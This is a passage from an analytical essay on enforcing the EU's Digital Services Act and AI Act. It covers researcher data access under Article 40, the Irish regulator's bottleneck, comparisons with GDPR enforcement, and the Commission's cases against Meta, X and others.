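The DSA does not define public data precisely, so platforms have been able to interpret the term narrowly. LK Seiling coordinates the DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory, a research project that monitors how Article 40 works. Seiling told Hendrix (2025), in *Why Independent Researchers Need Better Access to Platform Data*, that researchers mostly received totals, such as numbers of likes and views, and comments "if you're lucky". For the YouTube study, such data could show that a misleading video was popular, but not whether recommendations had made it popular.

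Researchers can report the outcome of their requests to the DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory's *DSA40 Data Access Tracker*. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026), an account of a talk by the Collaboratory, says that X had rejected about three quarters of the applications reported by March 2026, while TikTok had approved about three quarters. Researchers with bad experiences may be more likely to report them, but that alone would not explain such a large difference between the two platforms. The Collaboratory also found that some platforms rejected applications on grounds the DSA does not allow.

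Even successful applicants cannot rely on the data they receive. Researchers who compared it with data they had scraped themselves repeatedly found gaps, so TikTok's high approval rate is little indication of the quality of its data. The Commission has since fined X, partly for obstructing researchers. In July 2026 it accepted the company's plan for complying, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

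### The first applications for non-public data

Regulators had received 49 applications for non-public data by 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the portal opened, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were about social media, and the topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features. The Commission described the applications as under assessment, although the Irish regulator had already refused at least one. In mid-2026 the law firm Matheson was still expecting the Irish regulator to make its first request to a platform.

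*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference on 16 September that regulators had still not approved any application. She said that regulators went through several rounds of questions with researchers before they would consider approval. By then, 80 working days had passed even for applications submitted in mid-May, so regulators must have refused these applications, extended the deadline or asked for more work. The platforms' data catalogues, which should help researchers write precise requests, were still superficial.

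*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how its authors' own application was refused. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities wanted to study how people made money from political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's faulty research API did not supply, and for non-public material such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines. They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026.

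The application had failed five of the seven criteria. The team could not prove their university affiliation because they had submitted documents in a language the Irish regulator does not accept. They had also said too little about their independence from commercial interests, their security measures, the amount and time period of the data they needed, and how they would protect personal data when they published. The day after the refusal, MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported that the regulator had issued guidance for applicants.

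Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for applying too early, and they support strict safeguards for such sensitive data. They advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure run by their university, with its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff involved from the start. One early refusal cannot show how regulators will treat better-prepared applications. But two members of the team had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 would work, so most other researchers would have known less about the procedure.

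That pilot lasted 18 months, had the support of the European Research Council, and brought scientists together with the Commission and national regulators. In *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), researchers from the pilot, had expected the first decisions to be slow because scientists concentrate on method and independence, while regulators and university data protection officers worry about legal liability. They also wrote that researchers often need data to win a grant, but without a grant many cannot afford the time and legal help needed to apply for data.

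In meetings with the pilot's researchers, some platforms suggested that academics state their hypotheses and let the companies test them. Pierri and colleagues objected that company research tends to produce results that suit the company. They cited a study of Meta's collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election. According to that study, the published research made Meta's platforms look better at limiting misinformation than they normally were, because it did not reveal temporary changes to the algorithm. Other platforms hinted at legal action against researchers.

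Pierri and colleagues recommended standard categories of data, model agreements so that each team would not have to negotiate its own, and dedicated funding for research under the DSA. They also wanted the law to cover large language models such as ChatGPT. The Commission partly did this in August 2026, when it designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). This brings ChatGPT within Article 40, but other language models are covered only if they belong to a designated service.

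### The load on the Irish regulator

Vermeulen warned in 2022 that most decisions would fall to Ireland, and they have. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated by September 2025, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Because it expects so many applications, it encourages researchers elsewhere in the EU to apply through their own national regulator. This spreads some of the early work, but Goanta and Iamnitchi learned that the Dutch regulator's assessment was only an opinion and that the decisive procedure took place under Irish law.

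The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, has tried to keep up by hiring. It grew from 40 people to 200 in its first two years and planned to exceed 300, according to its job advertisement *Assistant Director, Vetted Researchers, 18 month fixed-term contract* (2025). The advertisement, for a senior post handling these applications, was published in December 2025, more than a month after the portal opened.

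Vermeulen also worried that national regulators would lack the knowledge to assess research methods and sensitive data. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access Supplemental Privacy Statement* lists "Expert Data" among the information the regulator handles when processing applications, which suggests that it consults outside experts or expects to. Pierri and colleagues likewise called for training for regulators and university data protection officers. The TikTok refusal was based largely on documents and safeguards, so it shows little about whether the regulator can judge a study's scientific merits. But it supports Vermeulen's concern about small universities, few of which have the legal and security staff that Goanta and Iamnitchi now recommend involving.

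The narrowed exception for trade secrets, which caused much argument while the law was being written, had not been tested by mid-September 2026. A platform can invoke it only after a regulator has approved an application and sent a request, and no application had reached that stage.

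## Enforcing the DSA and the AI Act, and the example of the GDPR

Researchers who need the Irish media regulator's approval are in much the same position as people who complain about Facebook under the GDPR. National authorities enforce the GDPR, and when a company operates in several countries, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment takes the lead. Someone in Vienna can complain to the Austrian authority about Facebook, but Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), investigates and drafts the decision. Authorities in other affected countries can object to the draft, and if they cannot agree with the DPC, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute with a binding decision.

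Because so many large platforms are based in Ireland, most of the important cases go to the DPC. By April 2021, almost three years after the GDPR took effect, the DPC had decided only 2% of the EU-wide cases it led, according to *Economic & Reputational Risk of the DPC’s Failure* (2021), a statement by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL). The ICCL, a campaign group, later calculated that 83% of the cross-border complaints the DPC received ended in an "amicable resolution" between the company and the person who complained. Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech, says Irish association* reported that figure and added that EDPB guidelines advise against such settlements for repeat offences or cases that affect many people. The ICCL also found that the EDPB had overturned 75% of the DPC's decisions in European cases.

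The DPC had imposed €4.04 billion in fines by January 2026, more than any other country's regulator, including eight of the ten largest GDPR fines since 2018, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026). But noyb, an Austrian group that brings many privacy complaints against large technology companies, says that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of the money. GDPR enforcement therefore looks far better when judged by the fines announced than by how long cases take or how much companies have paid.

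### The 2021 article on political micro-targeting

Vermeulen's writing on the GDPR is mostly about what the law permits, and he has said little about how authorities share cross-border cases. His main work on a possible GDPR breach is *Reflections on the murky legal practices of political micro-targeting* (2021), an article with Cristina Blasi Casagran, a law scholar at the Autonomous University of Barcelona. Political micro-targeting means using voter data to send tailored messages to small groups of voters. The article examines two advertising tools and finds problems with consent, excessive profiling, privacy settings and the question of who counts as the controller. It concludes that the practice was probably unlawful unless parties and platforms changed it significantly.

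Blasi Casagran gives the reasoning in more detail in *Analysing Political Micro-Targeting from a GDPR Perspective* (2022), part of an early version that she published under her name alone. With one of the tools, a campaign picks characteristics, such as 35-year-old women in Paris who care about the environment, and Facebook finds the people who match. She considers Facebook the only controller in this case. With the other, the campaign uploads contact details it already holds, and Facebook matches them to accounts. A Bavarian court ruled in 2018 that the platform and the advertiser are both controllers of this data, so each needs a legal basis. Platforms had long argued that they merely process it for the advertiser.

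Like Vermeulen in his essay, she doubts that consent bundled into a platform's general terms is valid. Political opinions are also special category data. The GDPR gives political parties some leeway to use them in elections, but in her view everyone else needs explicit consent. When she checked Facebook's settings in December 2020, users could leave some advertisers' lists but could not avoid targeting by age or location, or refuse political advertisements altogether. She acknowledges the counterargument that human rights law strongly protects political speech and may limit how far regulators can restrict such advertising.

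If this analysis is right, a common campaign method violated the GDPR throughout the EU while the authorities already had the power to act. The DPC would have led any EU-wide case against Facebook. The EU later passed a separate law on political advertising, which entered into force in April 2024, according to *Regulating Political Advertising in the EU*. A new law can clarify the rules, but it does little to speed up enforcement of existing ones.

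### The Commission's powers under the DSA

The DSA's negotiators tried to avoid the same bottleneck. *The Enforcement Aspects of the DSA* noted during the negotiations that some of the most significant changes national governments made to the Commission's draft concerned supervision. Under the final law, the Commission alone enforces the special duties of the largest platforms, including risk assessment and data access. It shares responsibility for their other duties with national regulators, who supervise smaller services themselves. The vetting of researchers, however, stayed with the regulator in the platform's home country, so the part of the DSA that Vermeulen cares most about kept a feature of the GDPR that had caused delays.

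The Commission usually begins a case by requesting information. It can then open formal proceedings and issue preliminary findings, which the company may answer after reading the file. If the Commission still finds a breach, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, compared with 4% under the GDPR. It can also close all or part of a case by accepting binding commitments.

The largest platforms published their first transparency reports under the DSA in autumn 2023. The reports cover matters such as how much content a company removes and how many moderators it has for each EU language. That November, Lemoine and Vermeulen (2023) noted in *The extraterritorial implications of the Digital Services Act* that people outside the EU could also read and benefit from them. Vermeulen wrote the piece with Laureline Lemoine, his colleague at AWO, for campaigners and researchers abroad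 who wanted to know whether the law could help them.

Lemoine and Vermeulen argued that foreign groups could do most by supplying evidence. Before a platform assesses its risks, they can document dangers it should consider, and once the assessment is public they can show regulators what it left out. The danger may begin outside the EU, for example with a foreign election or a harassment campaign, as long as it affects people inside. Lemoine and Vermeulen expected platforms to include such risks only when they were both severe and likely. Foreign groups can also file complaints on behalf of users in the EU. An Israeli organisation could complain for Jewish citizens in Europe, but a Berlin organisation could not do so for Rohingya in Bangladesh, because they are outside the EU.

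They also wrote that, unlike the GDPR, the DSA gives individuals no right of action, so a complaint mainly alerts the regulator. This understates what courts can do, because Article 54 lets users seek compensation for losses from a breach, and the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom has since won a case against Meta under the DSA. Meta had to change Facebook and Instagram in the Netherlands so that users could properly choose a feed that does not rely on profiling. The Commission is therefore less of a bottleneck than the DPC was for the GDPR, at least for duties clear enough for a national judge to apply.

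### The case against Meta

In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against Meta over Facebook and Instagram. It was concerned about deceptive advertising and about the lack of an effective tool for outsiders to monitor public debate in real time before the European elections that June. EUbusiness reported that the case also covered the systems for reporting illegal content and appealing against Meta's decisions, as well as researchers' access to public data. The Commission already had cases open against X, TikTok and AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, but Vermeulen called this one the most important action under the DSA to date. That was a reasonable description, because the case tested several central duties on two of Europe's biggest social networks just before an election.

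Progress has been slow. In October 2025 the Commission accused Meta in preliminary findings of design choices that hid options from users, according to TechRepublic's *EU Accuses Meta and TikTok of Breaching Digital Rules*. It accepted commitments from Meta to provide easily accessible complaints systems on 30 November 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026).

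Three days later, the Commission issued preliminary findings on scam advertisements. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reported the Commission's view that millions of these advertisements had been displayed billions of times in the EU, some with AI-generated versions of public figures who claimed to have made money from an investment. The Commission wants Meta to take steps such as verifying advertisers' identities and warning banks early about suspicious content. Meta had identified the risk in its first annual assessment, but the risk remained largely unchanged through the next three. Lemoine and Vermeulen hoped outsiders would point out this kind of failure to regulators.

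Meta can still contest these findings. After two years and seven months, the case Vermeulen considered the most important has led to commitments but no fine. Any decision now would come too late to help people monitor the 2024 election.

### The fine on X

The first fine under the DSA went to X instead. On 5 December 2025, 17 months after its preliminary findings, the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches. The Commission did not publish the decision, but a Republican-led committee of the US House of Representatives released all 183 pages at the end of January. *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) then examined the decision's reasoning.

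One breach concerned the blue checkmark, which Twitter had given to accounts whose identity it had confirmed. After Musk bought the company, X sold the mark to subscribers, including anonymous ones, without changing how it looked. It also made subscribers' replies more prominent. X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application. A user who wanted to know what the mark now meant had to go through three clicks, a pop-up and a separate help page. The Commission considered this deceptive design.

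X had also made its archive of advertisements hard to use. People could search only for one named advertiser in one country, so they could not find campaigns they did not already know about. Before delivering a report, even an empty one, the tool ran 100 checks of two seconds each. A French research institute found that the archive contained only 58% of the advertisements X had shown to a sample of French users, and the Commission's research supported this finding.

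Finally, X breached its duty to give researchers public data, described in the previous section. It approved no applications before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8% of them by that May. It rejected some applicants only because they were based outside the EU, although they were studying risks within it. Successful applicants could download a million posts a month, a tenth of what Twitter's old academic programme had allowed, and X still banned them from collecting posts with their own software.

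The Commission relied partly on independent studies and expert interviews, which supports Vermeulen's view of researchers as quasi-auditors. But Fabbri doubts that similar evidence will be enough to answer harder questions, such as whether TikTok's feed is addictive. Outsiders can hardly answer such questions without the company's internal data, as in Vermeulen's YouTube example.

### Vermeulen on political pressure

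The day before the fine, US Vice President JD Vance accused the EU of "attacking American companies over garbage". In the preceding days, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said the EU must change its digital rules to get a deal on lower steel and aluminium tariffs. But Vermeulen told Jahangir (2025), in *Brussels Fines Musk’s X €120M, Firing Shot in Transatlantic Tech Showdown*, that enforcement was still driven mainly "by mounting pressure inside the EU, not by American politics".

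He cited the timing as evidence. An EU court had just rejected Amazon's challenge to its designation as a very large online platform, which strengthened the Commission's legal position. The European Parliament was also planning a special committee to examine whether the Commission had been forceful enough. Jahangir also reported that French President Emmanuel Macron had complained about the pace, and that national ministers discussed tighter enforcement on the day of the fine.

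All this is good evidence of why the Commission finally acted, but weaker evidence of why the decision took so long. American pressure could have slowed the case even if European pressure eventually ended it. In July 2025, Verfassungsblog's *Independence as a Desideratum* described fears that trade talks with the United States might halt DSA enforcement. It argued that the Commission's political role conflicts with its work as an enforcer, and called for alternatives. Moving cases from Dublin to Brussels had avoided one bottleneck, but it gave them to an institution that also negotiates trade deals.

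If pressure within the EU is the main force, enforcement should have continued after the fine despite American objections, and it did. In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu, another Chinese-owned marketplace, €200 million. It had earlier announced, in *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, its preliminary finding that the company did too little to keep illegal products off its site. In July, according to Chapman's *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design* (2026), the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal products and preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram were addictive by design and that TikTok had failed to make minors' accounts safe. In November the EU told TikTok to change its feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

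The size of the fines is less clear evidence of American influence. The Commission fined both Chinese marketplaces more than it fined X, which weakens the claim that the DSA exists to attack American companies. It could also mean that the Commission is more cautious with American companies. The breaches differ too much for the amounts to establish either conclusion.

### Critics of the Commission's approach

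By the time it fined X, the Commission had opened 14 formal proceedings and issued preliminary findings in six. It had done more in the DSA's early years than people might have expected from the DPC's record under the GDPR. But the comparison favors the Commission, because it can choose its cases, while privacy authorities must deal with the complaints they receive. Macron warned that the EU would lose credibility without results.

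Others object to the Commission's secrecy. It generally presumes that the evidence it collects is confidential and does not publish its requests for information. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025) used the X case to show how little outsiders can learn about an investigation's methods and sources. The European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, had also reprimanded the Commission on similar grounds, according to Tech Policy Press' *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*. Companies have trade secrets to protect, but Fabbri points out that researchers could in principle have reproduced most of the evidence against X without confidential information. If the Commission published its decisions, people who want to supply evidence, as Vermeulen and Lemoine encouraged them to do, could see what kind of proof it accepts.

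Chapman, who works at a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, is more concerned with what happens after a decision. He calculates that Meta takes in about $650 million a day, so a fine as large as AliExpress's would cost it roughly one day's revenue. The maximum fine, 6% of annual revenue, would equal about three weeks' revenue. He wants the Commission to specify the design changes it expects and have independent monitors measure their effects. AliExpress had already accepted a monitoring trustee as part of its commitments in June 2025, but it was still fined over other parts of the case.

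American critics think the Commission already does too much. The Trump administration has called the DSA "Orwellian" and a form of censorship. The X decision is poor evidence of censorship, since none of the three breaches concerned opinions users posted. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, summed up the policy as "If you comply, you don't get a fine," and TikTok avoided a fine over its own advertising archive by agreeing to improve it.

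The objection is stronger against the duty to reduce systemic risks. Harm to elections or public debate can come from lawful posts, and a company facing a large fine may find it safer to hide too many of them than too few. The Commission was still investigating X's handling of illegal content and its algorithms, where judgments about speech are harder to avoid. Publishing its reasoning would help here too, because people could check whether it had asked a company to suppress lawful views.

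Lemoine and Vermeulen thought the DSA would probably have little direct effect on platforms' behaviour outside the EU, though some Americans also fear that European rules will decide what they can read at home. Platforms should generally remove content only in the countries where it is illegal. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in 2019, when it ruled that EU privacy law did not require Google to remove search results worldwide. But as Lemoine and Vermeulen acknowledged, the same court set no territorial limit in a defamation case against Facebook that year, so a member state might try to require removal in other countries too.

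### Enforcement of the AI Act

Vermeulen has no known publications or public comments on the enforcement of the AI Act. The Act splits enforcement between national market surveillance authorities, which check most AI systems, and the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate the developers of these models, order them to fix problems and fine them. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the law firm WSGR.

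The maximum fine for these developers is 3% of worldwide turnover, lower than under the DSA or the GDPR. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that slowed GDPR enforcement, where national authorities had uneven resources and applied the law inconsistently.

In July 2026, an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved more of the enforcement work to Brussels. The AI Office now also supervises certain AI systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the maker of the underlying model, and AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including AI used in law enforcement, border management and the courts. The amendment also gave the office new powers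 to investigate.

The same law postponed the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 and banned some further uses of AI, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). National authorities must therefore wait to enforce many of the rules on high-risk systems. For AI built into the largest platforms, the Commission now enforces both the DSA and much of the AI Act, so doubts about its independence and openness in DSA cases also apply to its oversight of these systems.
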